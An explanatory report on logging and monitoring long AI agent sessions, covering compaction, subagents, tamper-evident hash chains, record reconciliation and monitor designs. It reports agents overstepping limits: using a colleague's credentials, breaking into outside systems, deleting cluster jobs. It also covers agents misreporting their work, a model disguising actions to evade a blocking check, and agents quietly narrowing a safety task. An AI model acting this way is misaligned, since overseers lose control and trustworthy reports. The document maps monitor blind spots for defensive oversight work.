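# Recording long AI agent sessions for monitoring: full logs, summaries and partial retention

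## What a long agent session is and why its record matters

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, searching the web or querying a database. It chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones. Companies use agents to write software, deal with customers and draft legal documents. A task can take anywhere from a handful of actions to thousands. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the longest-running models work by themselves for hours, days or even weeks.

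*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, found that they rarely followed an agent in real time. They glanced at it occasionally or reviewed only what it delivered. This is probably because they gave their agents small and mostly simple jobs. A job that runs for days is harder to watch, and far more can happen in it before the agent delivers its work.

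An agent's output is weak evidence of how the agent produced it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that two runs can end in the same output even though one took unsafe steps along the way. An agent that fixes a bug may have worked out the fault, or it may have copied the fix from the project's version history. Finding out which it did depends on what the software recorded during the session and what someone kept afterwards.

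### How an agent works

Ordinary software, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, surrounds the language model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call.

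A *step* is one model output, the tool call it makes and the result that comes back. (Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, calls this a "turn", whereas Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the agent's closing reply.) A *session* is one continuous piece of work on a task, from the first instruction to the last action. Its *transcript* is the ordered text of the instructions, model outputs, tool calls and results, plus the model's reasoning where available. An *environment log* is a record produced independently of the agent's own software by the systems the agent acts on, such as the shell, the network or a database.

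The agent's closing message deserves some caution because it is the agent's own claim about its work. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it changes on the machine, and that a message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for" mainly marks the end of the loop. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security firm NormCyber, describes agents that delete data or bypass a control and then report that the task went fine. He gives no figures for how often this happens.

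A model's *context window* is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that one call to the model can use, input and output together. Since the harness keeps appending results, a session with hundreds of tool calls can fill the window. The usual remedy is *compaction*, in which the harness replaces the older part of the working text with something shorter and the session continues. In an early version of Codex, the user triggered this by hand and the model wrote a plain summary. Codex now compacts automatically once the text passes a set length, and the replacement includes an encrypted item that people cannot read, which carries forward the model's understanding of the conversation. Anthropic's software summarises the older history and keeps the most recent exchanges. The company warns developers that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

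Compaction shortens the text the model works from. It does not have to alter the stored transcript, and Anthropic's software lets a developer run a program just before each compaction to archive the full text. But someone who later obtains only the agent's working context will find a summary in place of the early steps.

Delegation has a similar effect. An agent can start *subagents*, other agents that do part of the task. In Anthropic's software, each subagent begins with a fresh conversation, and only its final response goes back to the agent that started it. The main transcript may therefore contain only one paragraph about work that took a subagent hundreds of steps, and the details exist only if the software also saved the subagent's transcript. The volume of text can be large. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) work through one evaluation of AI research ability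 in which an agent and its subagents generated almost 13 million tokens.

Many models also write out *reasoning*, often called chain of thought, before they act. This can be the most informative part of the transcript for an investigator because, as Kirgis and colleagues observe, intent often appears there before any action reflects it. Whoever runs the agent does not always receive the full reasoning. Codex, for example, receives a summary from OpenAI's servers and an encrypted version that only the servers can open. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) also caution in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that written reasoning is not always faithful to the process behind a model's outputs.

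### A session of 400 steps

In an invented example, a developer asks a coding agent to repair a program and tells it to stay inside one project. The session takes 400 steps. In steps 120 to 124, the agent opens a colleague's credentials, which lie outside the project, and uses them to query a database. At step 125, it deletes its temporary copy of the credentials. At step 200, the context window fills and the harness compacts the conversation. The agent then finishes the repair properly and writes in its final report that the tests pass.

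The tests do pass, so the report is true, but it doesn't mention the database. From step 201 onwards, the agent works from a summary of the first 200 steps, and the remaining work doesn't require it to mention the credentials again.

In variant B the agent does everything the same way but leaves the credentials in a configuration file. Someone who inspects the project after the session can find them there, although the file alone would not show what the agent did with them.

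### Monitors and their errors

With sessions this long, companies hand much of the checking to a *monitor*, which is a program, usually another language model, that reads records of a session and scores how suspicious they are. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes this arrangement at frontier AI companies, where the monitor flags some transcripts and human reviewers examine those and decide what to do. This is called *offline monitoring* because the review happens after the agent has acted, so it could expose the database query of step 124 but could not have prevented it.

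In *Telling FIBS* (2026), one such monitor receives the user's task and the transcript so far, including the arguments and results of each tool call. It must judge whether the agent did anything that the user did not ask for or would not want, and return a score from 0 (certainly nothing) to 100 (certainly something). The monitor is also told to expect legitimate exploration and reading, so it might well pass over the agent opening the colleague's file. The query that follows is much harder to excuse, if the monitor also has the original instruction to stay inside the project.

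The monitor flags any session that scores above a threshold chosen by its operator. The *true-positive rate* is the share of bad sessions that it flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of good sessions that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. Access to the agent's reasoning can help the monitor catch more bad sessions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from the evaluation organisation METR in which this access raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%.

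Because misconduct is rare, even a small false-positive rate can make most of a monitor's flags wrong. Suppose that 100 sessions in 100,000 are bad, and that a monitor has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 80 bad sessions and 999 good ones, so fewer than one flag in thirteen is correct. Real volumes are higher. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of which OpenAI's own testers had provoked. At that volume, a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would have produced tens of thousands of false alerts.

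### Recording, keeping and reading

When a company says it logs what its agents do, it may mean any of three separate acts, each of which can fail while the others work. A program has to *record* the event when it happens, someone has to *keep* the record until it is needed, and a person or a monitor has to *read* it.

Charnock and colleagues report an incident in which both recording and monitoring failed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because software containers had reset or runs had ended early. The monitors that OpenAI uses to read its agents' reasoning did not run on these cybersecurity tests, so they did not read the transcripts that did exist. OpenAI had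 reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic went unmonitored. The share of agent activity that a monitor reads is its *coverage*, which can be high for one category of activity and zero for another. METR found that monitoring at Anthropic missed subagent calls entirely.

How long a session's log is kept depends on the developer's retention policy and its contracts with customers. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete logs for a default period and extend it when an investigation needs them. They cite as a model Anthropic's 2025 practice of keeping ordinary inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years where the company had detected a violation of its policies. Under *zero data retention*, which some customers obtain, the provider does not keep prompts and outputs after processing them. Incidents can take longer than 30 days to discover. According to Infosecurity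 Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, an OpenAI agent got round the access restrictions of an Australian government portal on 18 June and reached non-public files, and the agency Services Australia received notice on 10 September. A log kept for only 30 days would have been deleted by then, twelve weeks after the incident.

The failures also differ in whether anyone can repair them. If nobody read steps 120 to 125, a later search can still find them as long as the transcript exists. But if the transcript was lost at step 200, or the container reset before the harness had saved anything, the steps can't be recovered and an investigator has to hope for traces elsewhere. Compaction is therefore a sensible time for a check. OpenAI now has a monitor review certain internal agents at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work, according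 to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*.

### Four questions for a record

How much of a record someone needs depends on what they want to find out.

A single clear trace can settle whether something improper happened. The query at step 124 would be enough, and in variant B the credentials in the configuration file might be too. Kirgis and colleagues note that, in general, a safety analysis may need to identify only a few incidents. Their example is an agent that deletes databases. Such events are rare and a person can check every alarm by hand, so the analyst should design the search above all to miss as few of them as possible.

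A trace is not enough to establish exactly what the agent did. The colleague whose credentials the agent used will want to know which tables it queried, what the queries returned and whether any of that data left the machine. Answering these questions requires the tool calls and their results, in order and with timestamps. It also requires a record of the agent's permissions at the time, since the same query may be a breach on one day and routine on another.

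*Was it deliberate or a mistake?* Ezell and colleagues distinguish an agent that performs its task badly, for instance because it overlooks or misreads information, from an agent that performs a task nobody wanted. They use these terms to classify observable failures and don't assume the agent has a human-like mind. In the 400-step session, the agent may have mistaken the credentials for the project's own, or it may have recognised whose they were and used them because its own access had failed. The deletion at step 125 is equally consistent with concealment and ordinary tidying up. To choose between these explanations, an investigator needs the instructions as the agent received them, the errors it met before step 120 and its written reasoning at the time, though that reasoning can mislead.

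*Can we show that nothing improper happened?* Answering this requires the fullest record, because the claim covers every step. A single bad step is enough for misconduct, so if one step of a 400-step session is missing, the other 399 cannot rule it out. Whoever makes the claim needs the record of the whole session, including the subagents, some reason to believe that the record has no gaps, and a reader who would have recognised misconduct on seeing it.

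A missing flag is weaker evidence of a clean session than it seems. Suppose a monitor reads 90% of sessions, chosen without regard to their content, and flags 80% of the bad ones it reads. It then flags 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of all bad sessions and misses 28%. If one session in 1,000 is bad, about one in 3,500 of the unflagged sessions is still bad. That lower rate is good enough for many purposes, but it is far from proof that any particular session was clean.

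The calculation also assumes that the 80% is correct, and outsiders can do little to check such a figure. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged everything that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees catch only the obvious cases. In the 400-step session, for example, the tests pass and the report is accurate, so employees would have no reason to flag anything. A monitor that missed steps 120 to 125 would still have flagged everything that employees did.

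## What a complete record contains, and how gaps in it are found

A full log lets someone who wasn't there reconstruct a session step by step, because it contains the exact text the model received, what the model produced, what the software then ran and what came back. Many logs have an entry for every step but are still incomplete, because the entries record that something happened and leave out the text.

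### The fields of a full log

The log has to begin with the instructions, word for word. These include the user's request, the harness's standing instructions and any configuration or memory files that the harness loaded into the prompt. If the log omitted the instruction to stay inside one project, the database query in the 400-step session could look legitimate. The log also has to list the tools and permissions the agent had.

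The log should record the exact model version that answered each request, because a provider can change the model behind a product name, along with settings such as the amount of reasoning allowed. It also has to include the outputs themselves, because rerunning the session can't be relied on to reproduce them. A model's output is usually partly random, and the files and databases will have changed since the original session.

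The exact model version also helps an investigator decide how far to trust the written reasoning, which may deserve less weight from one model than from another. In its August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers of its own models, Anthropic admitted that training had accidentally exposed models' reasoning to the process that calculates their rewards (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). A model trained this way can learn to write reasoning that earns a good score. Anthropic estimated that this affected 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, and it believes Mythos Preview's reasoning became harder to monitor as a result.

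For each tool call, the log needs the full arguments, the full result, and the start and end times. Harnesses often shorten a long result before passing it to the model, and a full log holds both versions. Suppose the query at step 124 returns 50,000 rows and the harness gives the model the first 200. The colleague whose credentials the agent used will care about all 50,000, since they reached the machine where the agent was working. Someone trying to understand the agent's next move needs the 200 rows, because the model saw only that part of the result.

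Results also matter when several agents share files. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog yage.ai, recounts an experiment in which several Claude agents worked on a safety research task and kept a common notebook. One agent was uneasy about the task, decided to refine existing techniques and stop looking for new ones, and wrote this decision in the notebook. Later agents did the same, while the automated scores still looked normal. Researchers discovered the change three days later, when someone read the notebook. To explain a later agent's behaviour, an investigator would need the notebook text as it stood when that agent opened it, which a log with full results contains.

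Each approval needs its own log entry that records who allowed the action, when, what the software showed them, and whether they allowed only that action or every action of that kind. The log should also record the permission setting in force at the time. Without it, a missing approval could mean either that the action didn't need one or that someone had turned the checks off.

Each subagent needs its own complete transcript, with an identifier for the session that started it and the step at which it started. Without that link, an investigator may have both transcripts but no way to tell that they belong together. Each compaction also needs an entry, with the text the harness removed and the text that replaced it.

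### What current guidance asks for

Published guidance tends to recommend recording less. *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends that every entry include a timestamp, identifiers for the agent, the session and the chain of operations, the type of operation, the reason for the decision and the outcome. Such entries are easy to search, but one that reads "database query, successful" would satisfy most of the list without showing which tables the agent had queried. AWS also offers a service that automatically captures reasoning and tool calls for agents running on its platform. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* recommends that organisations record all three items in its title and lists products that can help, but it does not specify any fields.

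AWS warns against logging only errors, because an investigator then can't reconstruct the sequence of events. In the 400-step session, every action in steps 120 to 125 succeeded, so an error log would contain none of them.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting data about running software, and many monitoring products support it. Its conventions for generative AI define fields for the model requested, the model that answered, the number of tokens, the conversation's identifier and the name of each tool. They also define fields for the instructions, messages, tool arguments and tool results, but software that follows the conventions leaves these out unless its operator turns them on, because the text can be large and can contain personal information. A company could therefore adopt the standard and get an entry for all 400 steps, but see steps 121 to 124 only as four uses of the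 shell, with their durations.

Recording full content can expose sensitive information. The full result of step 120 is a colleague's password, and a log that includes it gives an attacker another place to steal it from. AWS advises removing personal information before the log reaches storage, because otherwise everyone who later reads the log can see it. But information removed at that point can't be recovered. If the software replaces the password and the account name with the word "redacted", an investigator can tell that the agent used some credentials but not whose they were.

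A compromise is to replace each sensitive value with a code calculated from the value and a secret key. Each value gets the same code wherever it appears, so an investigator can see that the credentials opened at step 120 are those used at step 124. Someone who holds the key can also test whether a code matches a particular colleague's account. This works for names and passwords, but less well for a customer's letter or a medical note, where the sensitive material is the text itself.

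### Where the record is made

Three parties can record a session. The model provider can store the requests it receives and the responses it returns. The agent software can store what the harness does. The systems that the agent acts on can keep an environment log. The table compares what each record would contain for the 400-step session and for some events that could occur in a similar one.

| Event | Model provider's record | Agent software's record | Environment log |
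|---|---|---|---|
| The developer says to stay inside the project | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent opens the colleague's credentials | The command, then whatever the harness sends back to the model | The command and its full result | Only if the system logs file reads |
| The agent queries the database | The query and the part of the result given to the model | The query and its full result | The query, under the colleague's name |
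| A person approves an action | Only if the harness mentions it to the model | Yes | No |
| A subagent works on part of the task | Yes, but perhaps as an unconnected series of requests | Only if the software saves subagent transcripts | Its actions, often under the same account as the main agent's |
| A script goes on running after its step has ended | The command that started it | The command that started it | Its network traffic and file changes, if logged |

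The provider's record doesn't depend on the customer's software. If an employee starts an agent with a home-made harness that saves nothing, the requests still pass through the provider's servers. The provider also has the model's original words, which customers may not. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic has summarised its models' reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4. For Claude Fable 5, it also uses a smaller model to replace much of the text written between tool calls with a shorter paraphrase. The aim is to stop competitors from training their own models on the output. As a result, even a customer who logs everything it receives will have another model's wording at some of the points where the agent explained what it was about to do.

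The agent software is the only one of the three that routinely handles approvals, permission settings, subagents and full tool results together, so its record comes closest to the full log described above. That record is also the most exposed to loss or tampering. The agent may be running commands on the machine that holds the transcript, a container reset can erase the transcript, and the employee who starts the session may be able to switch logging off.

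An environment log is much harder for the agent to influence if the agent has no administrative access to the system that produces it. AWS recommends supplementing the agent's own logs with its CloudTrail service, which records requests made to a company's cloud account. AI companies keep such records as well. The published history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists an October 2024 plan to store the company's main security logs centrally and search them for suspicious events.

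These logs lack context. The database's entry for step 124 shows a permitted account running a valid query. The account belongs to the colleague, so the obvious conclusion is that the colleague ran it. Giving every agent its own account helps with ordinary actions, but in this example the agent has stopped using its own account.

### The cost of storing and reading a session

Suppose each step of a 400-step session adds 5,000 tokens and each token takes 4 bytes. A log that stores each piece of text once needs 400 × 5,000 × 4 bytes, or 8 MB, about the size of two or three phone photos.

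Storing every request whole takes far more space, because the harness sends the accumulated text back to the model each time. With each step's new text included, the first step involves 5,000 tokens, the second 10,000 and the last 2 million. The total over 400 steps is 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 400), or 401 million tokens, which comes to 1.6 GB. Few models could accept the longest requests, so in practice compaction would keep the total down. If the harness compacts every *c* steps and the summaries are short, the total for *n* steps of *m* tokens is roughly *m* × *n* × (*c* + 1) / 2.

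| Method | Tokens stored | Space |
|---|---|---|
| New text only | 2 million | 8 MB |
| Whole requests, compaction every 40 steps | 41 million | 164 MB |
| Whole requests, compaction at step 200 | 201 million | 0.8 GB |
| Whole requests, no compaction | 401 million | 1.6 GB |

The repetition can help recover lost entries. If the entry for step 124 is missing, its text still appears in the 76 requests for steps 125 to 200. Whole requests also show exactly what the model received. A log of only the new text at each step shows this only if the harness records every time it drops or edits earlier material.

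Getting that second benefit takes little extra storage. The software stores each piece of text once, labeled with a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the text. For every request, it also stores the ordered list of hashes. With one 32-byte hash for each step's text, the lists for all 400 requests add about 2.6 MB. Anyone can then rebuild any request exactly, but the record no longer contains spare copies of the text.

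Having a monitor read a log costs much more than storing it. As an illustration, suppose the monitor's input costs $3 per million tokens and storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month. Storing the 8 MB log for a year then costs about a fifth of a cent, and storing the 1.6 GB version costs 38 cents. Reading the 2 million tokens once costs $6, excluding the monitor's output. Even at a tenth of that price, one reading would cost more than storing the largest version for a year. The AI research evaluation of almost 13 million tokens that Pilditch and colleagues describe would take up about 52 MB and cost $39 to read.

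A company that runs 10,000 such sessions a day produces 80 GB of new text daily. Storing one day's text for a year costs about $19, while reading it once costs $60,000. Storage cost is therefore a poor reason to discard the text of agent sessions, and privacy and security are better reasons. The cost of reading gives a company a strong incentive to store everything and have monitors read a fraction of it.

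### How to tell whether someone has changed a log

An agent that can run commands on a machine may be able to edit files there, including its own transcript. A person with administrative access can also edit the transcript, perhaps to hide what happened in an incident. The usual protection combines a store designed to prevent changes to old entries with a calculation that reveals any changes made anyway.

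The log should be stored where the agent can't alter it. The agent software sends each entry to a separate service as soon as the step ends, using an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them. If the software sent entries only once an hour, the agent would have up to an hour to alter the local copy, and a container reset during that time would delete any unsent entries. For logs that a company may need as evidence, AWS recommends Object Lock in Compliance mode, a storage setting that prevents changes.

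The calculation is a *hash chain*. It works because changing even one character of a text produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same hash as the first.

1. The logging service gives each entry a number and a time.
2. It calculates the entry's hash from the number, the time, the text and the hash of the previous entry. For step 124, this is h₁₂₄ = H(124, time, text, h₁₂₃), where H is the hash function.
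3. At intervals, it copies the latest hash to another system, under the control of different people.
4. To check the log, an auditor recalculates every hash from the first entry onwards and compares the results with the stored hashes and with the copies.

Suppose someone later edits the entry for step 124 to remove the database query. The auditor's value for h₁₂₄ no longer matches the stored one, and neither do the later values, since each depends on the one before. Deleting steps 120 to 125 also causes a mismatch, because the entry for step 126 includes a hash that the auditor can't reproduce from step 119.

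A person with full control of the log could recalculate all 277 hashes from step 124 to step 400 in well under a second, and the altered chain would be consistent. Detecting the change therefore requires the copies in step 3 of the procedure. If another system holds the original h₁₅₀, the new value will differ from it, but if the last copy was of h₁₀₀, the forgery succeeds. An auditor also needs a saved copy of h₄₀₀ to notice that the last ten entries have been cut off, because the remaining 390 still form a valid chain.

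A company could publish these hashes without revealing anything useful about the text. That would help outsiders in disputes over what a company knew. In August 2026, US Congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic for logs of several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. After the company answered, Casar (2026) wrote back to complain that it had not released them. If a company publishes the hashes at the time of an incident and releases the logs a year later, readers can check that nobody edited the logs in between.

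The chain protects entries only from the moment the logging service receives them. If the harness crashed during steps 120 to 125 and sent no entries for them, the service would number the remaining 394 entries in order and produce a valid chain. It would do the same if the harness sent false entries. An auditor can therefore use the chain to confirm that the log is unchanged, but not that it is complete.

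### A session with no log

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes a case in which no log existed. The report was published on 14 August and covers events up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Section 5.2.5 is about "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources", in the words of its heading as thezvi reproduces it.

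According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging this employee's use of AI, and its automated offline monitoring didn't cover it either. Old instructions that were still in place caused the agent to start subagents with a setting that skips permission checks, and these subagents were not monitored. One of them deleted a large number of jobs from the cluster, which is how people at the company found out that these agents were running.

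Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but acknowledges that it can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and a fairly small amount of text might have settled whether it was right. If the deletion command used a search pattern meant to match the subagent's own jobs, and the pattern matched too many, that would support the explanation. A command that listed other people's jobs by name would count against it. The reasoning just before the command would also help, as would the output of any earlier command the subagent ran to find its own jobs. A cluster's own log can establish the damage by showing which account deleted which jobs and when, but a mistaken deletion and a deliberate one can look identical there.

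The case also shows that one session can escape several safeguards at once, since the same subagents were not logged or monitored and their permission checks were skipped. If the subagent had deleted nothing or done something less conspicuous, the company might never have known that these subagents existed.

ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. The Risk Report, in a passage that thezvi quotes, concedes that offline monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

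Anthropic could say much more about the same kind of behaviour where monitoring was in place. It reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, very rarely launched subagents with permission checks disabled. These cases, together with those in which the model worked around classifiers or broken permission controls, made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task. It needed the text of the completions both to count the cases and to judge the model's purpose. Because these findings cover only monitored completions, they can't show what happened in the unlogged session.

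Other companies are likely to have unlogged agents too. *Zero risk isn't the job*, Anthropic's guide for heads of security, warns that employees who are refused permission to use agents will use them unofficially, with "zero telemetry". The employer then has no transcript and no entry showing that one should exist.

### Comparing independent records

To find an event missing from one log, an investigator needs another record that includes it. Comparing the two is called *reconciliation*. Accountants do the same when they check a company's books against its bank statements.

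Suppose the agent software's log of the 400-step session lacks steps 120 to 125. The log has 394 entries and a valid hash chain, but the provider's usage record shows 400 requests. The difference shows that entries are missing, and the times of the requests show where. The token counts also show a gap. The request for step 126 is about 35,000 tokens longer than the request for step 119, but the two steps are consecutive in the log, and one step should add only about 5,000. These checks work even if the provider did not keep the text. If it did, the request for step 126 contains all the missing steps.

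The investigator can also compare the agent software's log with the environment log. The database recorded a query at the time of step 124 that has no matching entry in the agent software's log. The omission would be obvious if the query had come from the agent's own account, but it came from the colleague's account, so the investigator has to match it by time and network address or ask the colleague.

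The transcript may also contain the result of a query that is missing from the database's own log. In that case, the tool may have returned a stored answer, the transcript may be false, or the log may have a gap.

Many mismatches will have harmless causes. A harness may resend a request that gets no answer, and clocks on different machines can disagree by several seconds. A script started in one step can open thousands of network connections that have no tool calls of their own. Comparing the records is much easier if the harness creates an identifier for each step and passes it to both the provider and the tools, so that it appears in every record.

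The yage.ai commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* proposes a simple addition in which the program that launches an agent writes the task's identifier, settings and target to an append-only log before the agent starts. If the session then crashes or its transcript disappears, an investigator would still know from the launch entry that the session had existed and what it was supposed to do. This would not have helped with an employee who launched the agent without using that program.

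The commentary also recommends testing safeguards by regularly feeding them something they should catch, and the same method works for logs. A log that has stopped working can look the same as a quiet period. To tell the two apart, a company can run a short test session every hour that opens a marked file and queries a test database, then check that both actions appear in every log that should contain them. If one is missing, the company learns of the fault within an hour.

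Reconciliation can also find omissions in a search. After scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic (2026) disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The company had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the search missed some that already existed. Staff noticed the missed transcripts in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident among them.

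Comparing two records gives an estimate of how many sessions are missing from both. Suppose the agent software logged 9,500 sessions in a month, a cluster's own log contains traces of 8,000, and 7,600 appear in both. The agent software captured 7,600 of the 8,000 sessions in the cluster's log, or 95%. If it also captured 95% of all sessions, there were 10,000 in total. The two records together contain 9,900 different sessions, so about 100 are missing from both.

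This estimate assumes that the two records fail independently, which is often untrue. According to ai.rud.is, a single configuration flag at Anthropic turned off both a safety classifier and the logging of what it would have flagged. An employee who uses an unofficial agent on a personal laptop may be absent from every log the company has. When the same sessions tend to be missing from both records, the overlap between the records is misleadingly large and the estimate is too low.

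## How a monitor reads a long session

Suppose the harness recorded all 400 steps of the example session and nobody has deleted or altered any of them. A monitor still has to find steps 120 to 125 among about 2 million tokens. It can score each step alone, read the whole transcript in one pass, or read it in chunks while keeping a summary of the earlier ones. Each method tends to miss different things.

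All three at least look at the agent's steps. *trajectory-judge* (2026) found that a model could not detect faults in those steps when it read only the user's request and the agent's reply, but could when told to check each step.

### Scoring each step alone

A step-level monitor reads and scores a single action, such as a command or a database query. The text is short, so the check can finish before the action takes effect. *StepSafe* (2026) argues that such a monitor has to learn when to intervene as well as what is unsafe. It should act after the risk becomes visible, while stopping the agent can still prevent the harm. In the example, that period begins when the agent opens the credentials at step 120 and ends when the query runs at step 124.

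The typical failure is missing context. The query at step 124 looks valid by itself because that step includes neither the instruction to stay inside one project nor the source of the credentials. Adding a few earlier steps may not be enough. One judge tested in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) reads the current step and up to two before it, so at step 124 its window would start at step 122, after the credentials were opened.

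False alarms also accumulate. If a monitor wrongly flags one good step in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 33%, of good 400-step sessions at least once. To keep that figure to 1%, it could wrongly flag only about one good step in 40,000.

### OpenAI's monitor for whole sessions

OpenAI met the missing-context problem in an internal model built to work for very long periods. Its July 2026 account describes a session in which the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to obtain them. After an automated check blocked the first attempt, the model disguised what it was doing so that the check no longer detected it. Each step could look acceptable alone, but nobody would have approved the outcome of the sequence. The model wrote openly, in its comments to the user and in its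 reasoning, that it was getting round the check. A monitor that read this text could have detected the behaviour much more easily than one that saw only the separate actions.

OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole session as it runs, checking for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an earlier OpenAI monitor that reviewed the tool use and reasoning of internal coding agents after their sessions had ended.

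Reading a session while it is still running can be expensive. A monitor that reread everything after each of the 400 steps would process 401 million tokens and cost about $1,200 at the earlier price of $3 per million. Rereading every 40 steps would reduce this to 11 million tokens and $33, but the checks could come too late. The monitor would check at step 120, just after the agent opened the credentials. If it flagged nothing then, its next check, at step 160, would come 36 steps after the database query.

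To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal environments where the model had previously taken misaligned actions. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. OpenAI warns in a footnote that the model may not attempt the same action in a replay, because its behaviour is partly random and the environment is imperfectly reconstructed. The old and new safeguards were therefore not tested on exactly the same conduct. Running both on the original transcripts would have compared their detection more cleanly, although it could not have shown what the model does after a pause. The replay also covered only environments where OpenAI already knew of misconduct.

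OpenAI does not report the number of environments, actions caught or false alarms. It says the first version was deliberately conservative, and it has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The low-severity label is also open to question, because in one missed case the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop. The command failed only because it timed out.

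### Reading the whole transcript in one pass

A monitor that reads the whole session at once can connect step 124 with step 120, and both with the original instruction. The monitor in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) reads the transcript all at once, but without the agent's reasoning. If it refuses or gives no valid score, the software records a score of 5. An operator who copies this rule and sets the threshold above 5 will pass every session the monitor failed to score, so it makes sense to count those failures separately.

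When a single pass fails, it is typically because the monitor misses a few important steps among many ordinary ones. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), the accuracy of automated evaluators was fairly stable on records shorter than 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several did worse than chance. In the example session, 32,000 tokens is about six steps. The evaluators also often failed to penalise a final safety violation that followed a series of successful, harmless turns.

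Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, compared one-pass reading with more gradual methods. They collected logs of teams of agents that had failed at a task, and three experts marked the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. A language model, GPT-4o, then had to identify both. In the step-by-step method it read the log in order and stopped at the first step it considered a mistake. In binary search it chose the half of the log that contained the error, then half of that half, and so on. The hybrid used one pass to choose the agent, then went through that agent's steps. These are the results for the longer logs, which came from a hand-built system:

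| Method | Average tokens used | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 17,106 | 57% | 4% |
| Binary search | 34,659 | 44% | 7% |
| Step by step | 87,720 | 36% | 8% |
| Hybrid | 149,177 | 57% | 12% |

Reading the log in one pass was better for finding who was responsible, which depends on the log as a whole, but worse for finding the exact step. When answers within five steps counted as correct, one pass was also best at locating the step, with 43% accuracy. An approximate location may be enough for a human reviewer. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the exact step was close to zero. GPT-4o is an old model, so these percentages probably understate what current models can do, but the trade-off between context and precision is likely to remain.

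### Reading in chunks with a running summary

The example session has 2 million tokens, which is more than most models accept at once. A monitor can read it in ten chunks of 40 steps. After each chunk, it summarizes what it has seen so far, then reads the next chunk together with that summary. It processes about as many tokens in total as it would in a single reading, but never many more than 200,000 at a time.

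When the monitor fails, it is usually because it had to choose what to keep before later steps showed what mattered. In the example, the third chunk ends at step 120, when the agent opens the credentials. If the monitor's summary mentions "a colleague's credentials, opened at step 120", the query in the fourth chunk looks suspicious. If the summary mentions only that the agent "looked at configuration files", the query looks normal. Errors in a summary can also persist. If a summary wrongly noted that the user had approved access to the database, every later query would look authorized.

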